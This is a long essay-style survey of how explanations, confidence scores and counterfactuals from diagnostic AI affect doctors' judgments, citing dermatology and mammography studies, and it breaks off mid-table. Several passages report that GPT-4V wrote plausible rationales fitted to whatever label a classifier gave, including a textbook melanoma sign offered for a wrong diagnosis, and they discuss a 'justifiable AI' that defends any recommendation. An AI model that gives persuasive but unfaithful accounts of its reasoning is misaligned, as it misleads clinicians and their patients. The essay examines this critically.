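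Some systems give their reasons as a list of clinical concepts. The one in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) first predicts which recognised signs a skin lesion has, then diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two signs of melanoma. The list is an accurate account of that last step, but how the network detected each sign remains opaque. The network learned the signs from 3,611 images that 14 dermatologists had annotated. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the study's data, the annotators already knew each lesion's true diagnosis. Someone who knows that a lesion is a melanoma will probably find more signs of melanoma in it, so the network may have partly learned to predict those signs for any lesion that looks malignant overall.

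A written rationale, which gives reasons in ordinary sentences, may not describe how the AI system reached its diagnosis. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used one model to classify photographs of skin and a language model, GPT-4V, to explain the result. GPT-4V generated text supporting whatever label the classifier returned, without reporting how the classifier had worked. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the text cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves, a textbook sign of melanoma. Even when one chatbot supplies both the diagnosis and the reasons, those reasons may not have produced the diagnosis. To find out, someone would have to remove the feature the chatbot cited and see whether its diagnosis changed.

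### Critical engagement

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that a transparent system lets a doctor treat its output much as she would a friend's argument. She can examine the reasons, judge whether they support the conclusion, and keep or revise her own view. In their main example, a doctor favours one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns that this ethnicity is associated with a genetic tendency to a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her mind.

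Lim and colleagues argue that the doctor would face a dilemma if the system were a black box and more accurate than human doctors. Keeping her own view would be worse for her patients on average, but following the system would mean giving up her judgment without knowing what was wrong with it, which they think would compromise her integrity. They quote Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel's remark that such a disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side".

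They accept that the doctor in the example would have chosen the same treatment if she had deferred to an opaque system, and that a more accurate opaque system might be the better choice overall. They conclude only that transparency gives her knowledge she can use with later patients and a chance to notice when the system has linked an ethnicity to a disease by mistake.

They call a system transparent if people can follow its structure directly, or if it is a black box paired with a second program that closely reproduces how it works. They leave open whether any useful black box can be paired with such a program. Most heat maps and written rationales would not meet this standard.

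Even an accurate account of how the system reached its recommendation may not help. In an example that Lim and colleagues discuss, Muralidharan and colleagues imagine an AI system that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient called Hal. The explanation is that the system gave heavy weight to Hal's liking for badminton. Lim and colleagues answer that playing badminton may be a proxy for an active life, and that Hal's doctor could use it to start discussing what he wants from treatment.

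But the doctor supplied that meaning. She could equally have guessed that the badminton players in the training data came from one hospital with unusual policies. Critics of explainable AI use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what an explanation reports and what a person takes it to mean. Lim and colleagues themselves warn that a doctor using a black box may supply her own explanation and deceive herself and her patient. The same risk exists when the system gives an explanation that needs this much interpretation.

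However, their demand for a faithful explanation seems stricter than their main example requires. The doctor changes her mind because she checks the genetic link herself. An explanation that misreported the computation would have helped her just as much if it had led her to check the same link. Similarly, a red patch on a spiky edge is useful to the radiologist if the edge really is spiky, regardless of how the software processed it.

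Faithfulness matters when the radiologist wants to use the explanation as evidence against the output. Suppose the red patch covers a metal marker that a technician stuck to the skin. She can dismiss the flag for that reason only if the marker actually raised the score.

### The dispute over approximate explanations

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations while accepting that they only approximate what a black box does. Their best-known opponent, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the original model, and nobody would need the original. Boris Babic and colleagues call these explanations "fool's gold" because they satisfy a doctor's wish to understand the system without improving her understanding.

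Experiments support the worry about false reassurance. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were real or empty. Mor Vered and colleagues found that some explanations worsened automation bias, people's tendency to follow automated output despite their own contrary evidence.

The defenders reply that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these, too, often fail to match the process behind the experts' judgments. But a dermatologist who explains a snap diagnosis of melanoma by an irregular border may withdraw it if she looks again and finds the border regular. GPT-4V wrote its explanations for Xu and colleagues after the label was fixed, so nothing it wrote could change the label.

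Their reply about prediction is more convincing. In a study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. A radiologist who has seen several hundred heat maps might learn that the software tends to mark folds of skin, and could then discount those flags. She would learn this by comparing many heat maps with biopsy results, so a doctor using the software for the first time could not learn it from one heat map.

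Reasons might still be good even if they have no connection to the computation that produced the recommendation. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a "justifiable AI", a language model that writes plausible justifications for another system's recommendation. Lim and colleagues compare it to a doctor hiring a brilliant rhetorician to defend all her decisions. Nobody should trust the doctor more for this, because the rhetorician could also defend her bad decisions. Better language models would make the problem worse unless they also flagged wrong recommendations.

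If the AI system's written reasons are equally convincing whether its diagnosis is right or wrong, their persuasiveness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the doctor's confidence in that diagnosis. The reasons may still mention a feature she had missed, and she can check whether it is there.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, thinks the most promising remedy for opacity is to design interpretable models from the start. In such a model, the explanation is the computation that produces the output, so a bad reason is evidence against that output. Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models have sometimes performed worse than black boxes on complex tasks. A hospital might therefore have to choose between a system whose mistakes its doctors can find and a system that makes fewer mistakes.

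### Written explanations in skin diagnosis

Xu and colleagues ran the largest recent test of these ideas, a pair of experiments that appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI system was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Each participant saw either the prediction and its confidence alone, or the prediction with a heat map, similar images, or text from GPT-4V.

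The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the AI system's help.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each type of explanation that helped more when the AI system was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made people follow the system more without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The written text had the best overall results only because the system was right five times out of six. On these figures, the text would have done worse than the prediction alone if the system had been right less than about 58% of the time, assuming each effect stayed the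 same size.

Three dermatologists had also rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI system's prediction was right, the advantage of written text over heat maps and similar images was most noticeable among the explanations the dermatologists had rated low. Lay people apparently responded more to the form of the text than to its content.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They looked at photographs of skin diseases, including a lymphoma of the skin, and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. The AI system was correct about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases without the system's help, and that rose by 21.5 percentage points with it.

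Written explanations helped the physicians least, improving their performance by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) reported that clinicians performed best with no explanation. But chance could easily account for the difference, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out. The preprint's plausible range for written explanations runs from 20.7 points worse than the prediction alone to 4.4 points better.

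Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them, and conclude that physicians resist the system's errors. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because physicians who are right about one case in nine have very little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the system's wrong one would have deferred to it completely, but her score would not have changed.

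A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives better support for the idea that training protects people from bad advice. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as getting answers right only when the AI was right. But a student who didn't know enough to diagnose the two or three cases the AI got wrong would also count as deferential, even if she had ignored its advice.

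The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, so the explanations may have helped them recognise when they needed a second opinion. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first.

### Explanations for specialists

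Earlier experiments had found little evidence that explanations help. Lim and colleagues report that Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised study with written cases of hospital patients and found that explanations did not improve results when clinicians did not really understand what the explanations implied. Jabbour and colleagues recommended involving clinicians in designing explanations and describing models to them in simple, standard language.

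In a test of the melanoma system that lists clinical signs, 116 clinicians diagnosed the same lesions first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Xu and colleagues cite the same experiment as consistent with their finding that explanations made no significant difference to final accuracy. An increase in confidence without an increase in accuracy is worrying for patients. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from familiarity, though, because the dermatologists were seeing each lesion for the third time.

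Later results are more favourable. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked dermatologists' eye movements while they used this type of explanation. In the part of the study with dedicated eye-tracking devices, their accuracy, measured as the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 84.0% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 86.3% with explanations. The improvement was statistically significant across both parts and didn't depend on the dermatologists' experience. This suggests that doctors with basic specialist training benefit from explanations about as much as more expert colleagues do.

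In an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024), described by Hatherley and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box alone. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, heat maps did not help lay people do this, probably because a radiologist can recognise whether the highlighted area contains a lesion, while someone without training sees only a coloured patch on a mole.

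Explanations can also mislead experts. Fregosi, in *How to Explain in XAI?*, describes a "white-box paradox", in which people trust a system too much because its logic seems understandable. She also reports that her group found a "halo effect", in which misleading explanations made decisions worse even when the AI's advice was correct.

### Systems that argue against their own advice

An ordinary explanation supports the system's diagnosis, but a doctor who disagrees wants to know specifically why that diagnosis is better than hers. Liedeker and colleagues showed eight specialists in neurology and epilepsy several types of explanation, including counterfactual ones. One type addressed this question by stating which features ruled out each of the other diagnoses. If a doctor suspects a faint and the system diagnoses a seizure, she can look at the features that supposedly rule out a faint and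 decide whether they do.

A system can also show evidence against its own answer. In *Let Me Think!* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues tested this in orthopaedic radiology. With each piece of advice, the doctor saw two earlier cases that closely resembled the patient's and had received the same advice, which had been right in one case and wrong in the other. Diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly, but the more experienced doctors valued the display.

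The lack of improvement is not very surprising, because one right case and one wrong case show only that the advice can be mistaken, which the doctor already knew, and not how often it is. If the system had been right in 90 of 100 similar cases, a display with one of each would make it look right only half the time. The two cases could help only if she noticed that her patient resembled one more than the other.

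Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, go further and remove the recommendation. The doctor instead sees two rival diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument, and decides between them like a judge. One version uses a single system to generate both arguments, and the other uses two opposing systems. Their planned comparison uses ten difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, five with a conventional recommendation that is right 80% of the time and five with rival arguments.

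Fregosi and her colleagues were still collecting data in 2025. She expected the conventional recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses, though she thought doctors would feel more responsible for their decisions when they had to judge between two arguments. A doctor who sees equally forceful cases for both diagnoses can't tell which one the system rates as more likely, and that rating is strong evidence if the system is right 80% of the time. Presenting both arguments makes more sense when the system is no more accurate than its users, or for training doctors.

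### When a reason should change the doctor's mind

A reason from the AI system should change the radiologist's confidence in her diagnosis if it identifies something she can check and the check succeeds. How much her confidence should change depends on how often such checks succeed when there is cancer and when there isn't.

Suppose a hospital reviews masses that its radiologists called benign and the software flagged. In each case, the radiologist had looked again at the marked spot and recorded whether she now saw something suspicious. If radiologists saw something suspicious in 80% of the masses that turned out to be cancer and in 30% of the benign ones, seeing something suspicious has a likelihood ratio for cancer of about 2.7, and seeing nothing suspicious has a ratio of about 0.29.

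When the system's reason doesn't convince the radiologist, whether she should override its flag can depend on how accurate the system is. In version A, a flag at Lunit's default threshold raised the probability of cancer from 1% to about 4%. If she looks again and finds a spiky stretch of edge, the probability rises to about 10%. If she finds nothing, it falls to just over 1%, which is below the 2% threshold for biopsy, so she can override the flag and keep her original plan. With the more accurate system assumed earlier, whose flag raised the probability to 15%, finding nothing would still leave it at about 5%, so she should order the biopsy even though she can't see what the software marked.

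A poor reason weakens a diagnosis more when the doctor is certain that the system used it. Suppose the melanoma software lists exactly two signs, and the dermatologist sees that one of them is a pen mark on the skin. The software's rule requires more than one sign to diagnose melanoma, so her finding is an undercutting defeater. It removes the support for the diagnosis, and she can return to her earlier estimate of the chance of melanoma. She shouldn't go below that estimate, because a pen mark isn't evidence that the mole is harmless.

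A foolish written rationale should be treated differently if a separate language model wrote it. It is then evidence that the language model explains badly, but it does not change the classifier's record of right and wrong diagnoses. The dermatologist should ignore the text and give the classifier's output the weight that its error rates support.

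## What the AI system's stated confidence adds

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) notes that clinicians typically receive confidence scores and recommendations from AI systems rather than reasoning, and imagines a lung nodule that a system scores at an 87% probability of malignancy. It depends on what the number means whether 87% really gives a radiologist who thought the nodule benign a much better reason to reconsider than 55% would.

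### What the number can mean

A model's raw score has not yet been compared with outcomes and, like the Lunit scores described earlier, may not match the chance of cancer. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, about 87% of the nodules that receive a probability of 87% turn out to be malignant.

A language model can also write that it is "87% confident" or "fairly sure". It generates those words in the same way as the rest of its answer, and they may have little connection with how often it is right.

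A single percentage does not show how uncertain the model's estimate is. Suppose the model gives two nodules the same 30% probability of malignancy. The training data contained thousands of nodules like the first, and 30% of those were malignant. The second lies beside a metal implant of a kind the model has rarely processed, and five separately trained versions of the model give estimates ranging from 5% to 70%. If the radiologist had to act at once with no other information, she would treat the two alike. But she usually has her own reading, and she should give it more weight against the second estimate than against the first.

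### How developers measure calibration

To check calibration, developers take past patients whose outcomes they know, group them by the probability the system gave, and count the cancers in each group. These are invented results for 1,000 patients:

| System's probability | Patients | Patients with cancer | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 40% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |

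The system overstates the risk in every group. *Before the Clinic* (2025) lists the usual ways to display or summarise such errors. A calibration plot shows the stated probabilities against the observed shares, and a perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of patients in each group. Here the gaps are 5, 10 and 20 percentage points, and the weighted average is 8. A fitted slope shows whether the probabilities are too extreme, and a fitted intercept shows whether they are too high overall.

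A system can have low calibration error and still be useless. Since 19% of these patients have cancer, a program that gave every patient a 19% probability of cancer would have no calibration error, but it wouldn't help a doctor tell which patients have it. The Brier score detects this problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting cancer as 1 and no cancer as 0. Lower scores are better. The system in the table scores 0.121, and the program that always gives 19% scores 0.154.

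A hospital can correct the system in the table by displaying 70% wherever the software returns 90%, and adjusting the other groups the same way. The accuracy of this correction depends on how many patients it is based on. With 100 patients in the top group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 79%.

### A calibrated score in a different clinic

Whether an AI system's confidence scores are calibrated depends on the patients as well as the system. Suppose developers calibrated a system in a specialist clinic where half the patients have cancer. Of 1,000 patients with cancer, 90 receive a score of 90%, and so do 10 of 1,000 patients without cancer. The score is accurate in that clinic because 90 of the 100 patients who receive it have cancer.

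Another hospital runs the same software on 2,000 patients, of whom 100 (5%) have cancer. If patients with cancer present the same way at both hospitals, and so do patients without it, 9 of the 100 with cancer and 19 of the 1,900 without it receive the 90% score. Only 9 of these 28 patients have cancer, so a patient with a displayed score of 90% has about a 32% chance of having cancer. At a prevalence of 1%, the chance would be about 8%.

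The software still tells cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. This score multiplies the odds of cancer by nine wherever it is nine times as common in patients with cancer as in patients without it, but the displayed percentage also assumes the first clinic's prevalence. A hospital that knows both prevalences can recalculate the percentage. The recalculated figure may be wrong if the second hospital's tumours are smaller and rarely reach this score, because the ratio may then no longer be nine.

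The built-in prevalence also matters when the radiologist combines the output with her own estimate. In version A she put the chance of cancer at 1%. If this software returned 90%, she might be tempted to split the difference and settle on about 45%. But her 1% already takes account of what she knows about this patient, so she should use only the factor of nine, which brings her to about 8%. (This assumes, as before, that the two readings are independent.)

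### Confidence that a language model puts into words

Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, asked three general-purpose models to diagnose skin conditions from photographs that patients had taken. Each model gave up to three diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from one to five. Across 318 cases, Dolphin and Knowles compared these ratings with how often at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same diagnosis.

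Dermatologists agreed more often with diagnoses that the models rated higher, but the models were overconfident. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview rated its confidence in a diagnosis five out of five, a dermatologist had listed that diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Calling this overconfidence assumes that five out of five means certainty, but a rating of five from a model or a doctor might not mean that.

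Another of their results, which doesn't depend on that assumption, is that the models' confidence in their leading diagnosis hardly varied, averaging 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. It also bore little relation to how confident the dermatologists were about the same case. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation ranged from 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a model rates nearly every diagnosis a four, a doctor who disagrees with it learns almost nothing from that rating.

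The comparison used dermatologists' opinions instead of biopsies, most skin complaints of this kind are not cancer, and Dolphin and Knowles left out the companies' most capable models. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) tested more models on how they divide 100% among four possible diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best. Several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had negative scores. So did several models adapted for medicine or radiology, which means that medical adaptation doesn't guarantee reliable percentages. Even when these low-scoring models listed a plausible diagnosis, they often gave too much confidence to the alternatives.

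Fine-tuning can make a model's stated confidence more meaningful, as *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found with models that answer questions about medical images. The researchers varied the visual and textual evidence to find out how the models used each, and penalised stated confidence that didn't fit the outcome. A doctor can't tell from the wording of an answer whether its developer did anything like this.

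### Why the more confident party should not simply win

Following whichever party is more confident does not reliably settle a disagreement. In Grote and Berens's case, the dermatologist and the algorithm are about equally confident, so this rule gives no answer. In other cases it can give a bad one. A radiologist who puts the chance of cancer at 1% is 99% confident that the mass is benign. The rule favors her judgment over that of software that puts the chance at 90%, so the patient goes home without a biopsy. Yet the combined probability calculated above was about 8%, four times the threshold for a biopsy.

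The rule does even worse if one party overstates its confidence. Suppose a doctor is right 85% of the time when she is 80% sure, and the software is right 70% of the time when it displays 95%. The software wins every such dispute because it displays the higher number, even though it is less reliable. Software that is perfectly calibrated on routine screening images could still be this overconfident on images of breasts that have had surgery. Comparing the two confidence levels is fair only if both parties are calibrated on the same kind of case.

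Even when the more confident party favors the more likely diagnosis, its stated probability is usually wrong. Suppose half the patients have cancer, the doctor's and the system's errors are independent, and both are calibrated. The doctor is 80% sure that a mass is benign, and the system gives a 90% probability of cancer. Cancer is more likely, but its combined probability is 69%. A doctor who adopted the system's 90% would ignore her own evidence that the mass is benign.

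Doctors' own confidence is an uncertain guide too. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) looked at 11 radiologists and sorted them by how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. Only two of the 11 fell into the best group when they worked without AI support. Across the radiologists and the AI model, high-confidence answers were right more often than low-confidence ones by about 16 percentage points. With support from the other party, the gap grew to 33 points. (A wide gap shows that confidence separates good answers from bad ones, though a person can have a wide gap and still be overconfident throughout.)

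*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that kidney specialists and obstetricians became significantly more confident with the AI system's help, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. A doctor who wants to weigh her confidence against the system's should therefore write hers down before she sees its output.

People seem to apply something like the rule. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of a participant's initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. That would be sensible if confident participants were usually right, but after seeing the AI's answers, participants were right 49.8% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%. Many must have kept answers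 they should have dropped.

### When calibrated confidence still misleads

Even when an AI system's stated confidence is well calibrated, a rational doctor may not be able to make the best use of it, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that her decision rule is monotone, meaning that if she would act given her own confidence and the system's confidence that the patient has the disease, she would also act if either were higher. They show that in some situations every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule, even though the system is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's confidence rises with the actual risk.

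In an invented example, the system gives 2,000 women a 4% chance of cancer and another 2,000 a 10% chance. The radiologist sorts all 4,000 cases into less and more suspicious before she sees the system's output.

| | System gives 4% | System gives 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist less suspicious | 30 cancers in 1,000 (3%) | 10 cancers in 1,000 (1%) |
| Radiologist more suspicious | 50 cancers in 1,000 (5%) | 190 cancers in 1,000 (19%) |
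| All women | 80 cancers in 2,000 (4%) | 200 cancers in 2,000 (10%) |

The bottom row shows that the system is perfectly calibrated. The radiologist's suspicion is also informative, since cancer is present in 2% of the women she finds less suspicious and 12% of the others. But among the women she finds less suspicious, the *higher* score goes with the lower risk. This could happen if the software gives high scores to old surgical scars, which the radiologist recognises as harmless. The 10% would then be an average over the scars and the worrying masses.

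With a biopsy threshold of 2%, the best rule is to biopsy everyone except the women in the top right cell. No radiologist would arrive at that rule by trusting the AI system's stated confidence, because the rule means doing a biopsy at 4% and sending home an equally unsuspicious patient at 10%. Compared with the best rule, doing a biopsy in both top cells adds 990 needless biopsies to find 10 more cancers, while doing it in neither misses 30 cancers to avoid 970 needless biopsies. A 2% threshold treats one missed cancer as equivalent to 49 needless biopsies, so each policy is worse than the best rule by the equivalent of 500 needless biopsies.

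Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a system's confidence aligned with the doctor's if the actual risk never falls when either party's confidence rises. If alignment is exact, some monotone rule is as good as any rule that uses the two confidences, and if alignment is slightly off, a monotone rule can still come close. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the system separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence. The software would take the radiologist's suspicion as an input and display 3%, 1%, 5% or 19%. This works only if she records her suspicion before seeing the system's figure and the hospital has enough past cases with known outcomes at every level of suspicion.

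The proof doesn't establish how often doctors meet such situations. It also relies on a narrow idea of rationality. A radiologist who knew about the scars could discount a high score on a scar, and would be more rational for doing so. The result matters most when she can't see why the scores go wrong and can only raise or lower her confidence as the score rises or falls.

The evidence so far comes from outside medicine. The 2023 paper reanalysed data on people who judged paintings, incomes, sarcastic comments and photographs of cities with an AI's help. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone at identifying cities, the task with the best alignment, and worse in the other three tasks. The tasks differed in many other ways, so alignment may not be the cause of this difference.

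Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, followed this up with an online card game played by 703 people. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability and could change the guess. The researchers controlled alignment by biasing which cards the player saw. When players' first guesses were poor, those in the better-aligned groups ended with the best available guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

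The biased cards may explain part of that difference, because they gave the groups different problems to solve. A cleaner comparison gave two groups equally misleading cards and used multicalibration to realign the AI for one of them. The improvement was about 2 points. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a finer adjustment to help more, but a card game doesn't establish that realigning a mammography system would change many diagnoses.

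### Systems that abstain, list several diagnoses or hand the case back

A system's confidence can also determine what it shows. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*, built a prototype that looks for breast cancer cells in lymph node slides. Depending on its confidence, it handles a case automatically, fills in a diagnosis for the pathologist to check, or leaves her to examine the slide by hand. *Just how sure are you?* simulated two similar arrangements, one in which the model makes a recommendation only when confident and another in which a clinician reviews its low-confidence answers.

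If an AI system abstains when its confidence is low, a doctor has more reason to reconsider when it does disagree with her. Suppose a system would diagnose 80 of 100 cases correctly, but abstains on the 30 where its confidence is lowest, 15 of which it would have got right. It then diagnoses 65 of the remaining 70 correctly, or 93%.

When the system withholds its diagnosis, the outcome depends on the doctor. If she can diagnose only 12 of those 30 cases correctly by herself, following the system in every case would have been better than relying on her own judgment in those 30. This is a real possibility. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which information about the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases where the AI had low confidence.

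All these arrangements need confidence ratings that are lower for harder cases. The models that Dolphin and Knowles tested would not have met this requirement, because their ratings were about as high on cases that the dermatologists found hard as on easy ones. Dolphin and Knowles advise against using such ratings to decide which patients a clinician should see.

A prediction set is a list of diagnoses long enough to include the correct one in, say, 90% of cases. In a common method called conformal prediction, developers run the system on past patients with known diagnoses and record the probability it gave to each correct answer. They find the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new skin lesion, the set contains every diagnosis whose probability reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 8%, and the system gives melanoma 48%, an atypical mole 37%, a harmless keratosis 9% and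 every other diagnosis less than 8%, the set contains the first three.

With such a set, a doctor can disagree with the system's top answer without choosing a diagnosis the system has ruled out. For example, a dermatologist who suspects an atypical mole disagrees with the top answer, but her diagnosis is in the set. The conflict is more serious if she suspects something outside the set. The 90% is an average across patients, so it can hide lower accuracy for some of them. If 5% of patients have melanoma, the set could include the correct diagnosis for only 60% of them and 92% of everyone else, which still averages 90%. Like calibration, the figure also depends on new patients resembling the old ones.

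### Experiments that vary how confidence is shown

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports a web-based experiment in which 28 healthcare professionals used an AI system for breast cancer diagnosis. When the system displayed high confidence, they trusted it considerably more, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. Low displayed confidence made them trust it less, agree with it less often and take longer. The sample was small, and the experiment compared successive phases, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the changes.

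*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of showing an AI system's probabilities and explanations in one experiment. In Wuhan, 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years chose medicines for patients in exam questions, rather than diagnosing cancer. GPT-4o advised them and was right about 73% of the time. Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw the top two with probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other. Half of each group also saw an explanation. The table gives the average probability that students finally assigned to the correct drug.

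| What students saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| One drug, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Without explanations, showing probabilities helped students when the AI was wrong and hindered them when it was right. These effects almost cancelled out: students averaged 68.1% overall when shown one drug and 67.7% when shown two with probabilities. On these figures, the probabilities would have helped overall if the AI had been wrong in more than about 30% of cases. They also did more than express doubt, because they came with a second drug for students to consider.

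In the study by Khanna and colleagues, explanations seem to have removed much of the protection that probabilities gave against wrong advice, without making probabilities harmful. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 percentage points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they didn't. The researchers draw the more alarming conclusion that a persuasive explanation turns stated uncertainty into false certainty, but chance could easily produce the difference between those two drops. Students who saw probabilities with explanations also still did better against wrong advice than students who saw a single drug with an explanation.

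Studies of other participants suggest that displayed confidence has a modest effect and does little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), just over 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict made no difference to this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer AI answers without improving their accuracy, so they must have rejected right answers along with wrong ones.

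According to the same review, Rechkemmer and Yin found that people's acceptance of a model's answers depends more on the accuracy they have observed than on its stated confidence. Doctors rarely observe that accuracy, because biopsy results arrive days later and often go to someone else. Gu and colleagues concluded from their sessions with eight pathologists that for high-stakes tasks, an AI system should give the doctor information to validate its confidence. For example, a hospital could show next to a score of 90% how many of its own patients with that score turned out to have cancer.

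## What counterfactual information adds

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. When the software contradicts the radiologist, she could ask what change to the mammogram would have changed its output. She could also ask whether the software would have flagged the mass even if the patient had no cancer, and what she would have concluded without seeing the flag.

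### Finding a change that flips the output

A counterfactual explanation is a statement or image showing what change in the input would have changed the AI system's output. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the basic method as a search. If *f*(*x*) is the output for a patient's data *x*, a program looks for the altered data *x*′ that minimise

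*d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

where *d* measures the distance between the two sets of data. The search can also penalise each feature it changes, because a doctor can take in a change to two features more easily than a change to twenty.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) used a method called CoMTE to explain a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within a day. CoMTE replaces as few of the patient's measurements as possible with those of other patients to bring the predicted risk below a cut-off. For one patient, the replacements were a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure.

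In a written case, the features are findings. You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, had language models alter selected findings and measure how far the probability of a diagnosis shifted. This method raised average accuracy for each of the seven models they tried. If a chatbot suggests cancer and gives an inverted nipple as the reason, a doctor could run a similar test by deleting that finding and asking again in a new conversation. If the diagnosis stays the same, either the finding played no part or the other findings were enough on their own.

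Images are harder to edit because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so developers use generative models. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on healthy mammograms only. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step. Theirs filled a box around each lesion with new tissue to match the surroundings and left the rest of the breast unchanged. A radiologist with over 35 years' experience rated 70 of these images and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which, and gave the altered ones slightly lower ratings. In a second assessment by six radiologists, the altered images were less convincing when the original lesion was larger. Garcia and colleagues made the images as extra training data for classifiers and did not test them as an aid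 to doctors.

### An artefact or the edge of the mass

Suppose the software gives the mammogram in version A a score of 0.40, and the clinic's threshold is 0.30. The mass has a short uneven stretch of edge, and a faulty detector has left a bright line across it. A heat map would colour that area without showing which of the two raised the score. An editing tool can change one at a time. These invented scores show two possible results:

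| Image given to the software | Score if the line matters | Score if the edge matters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.40 |
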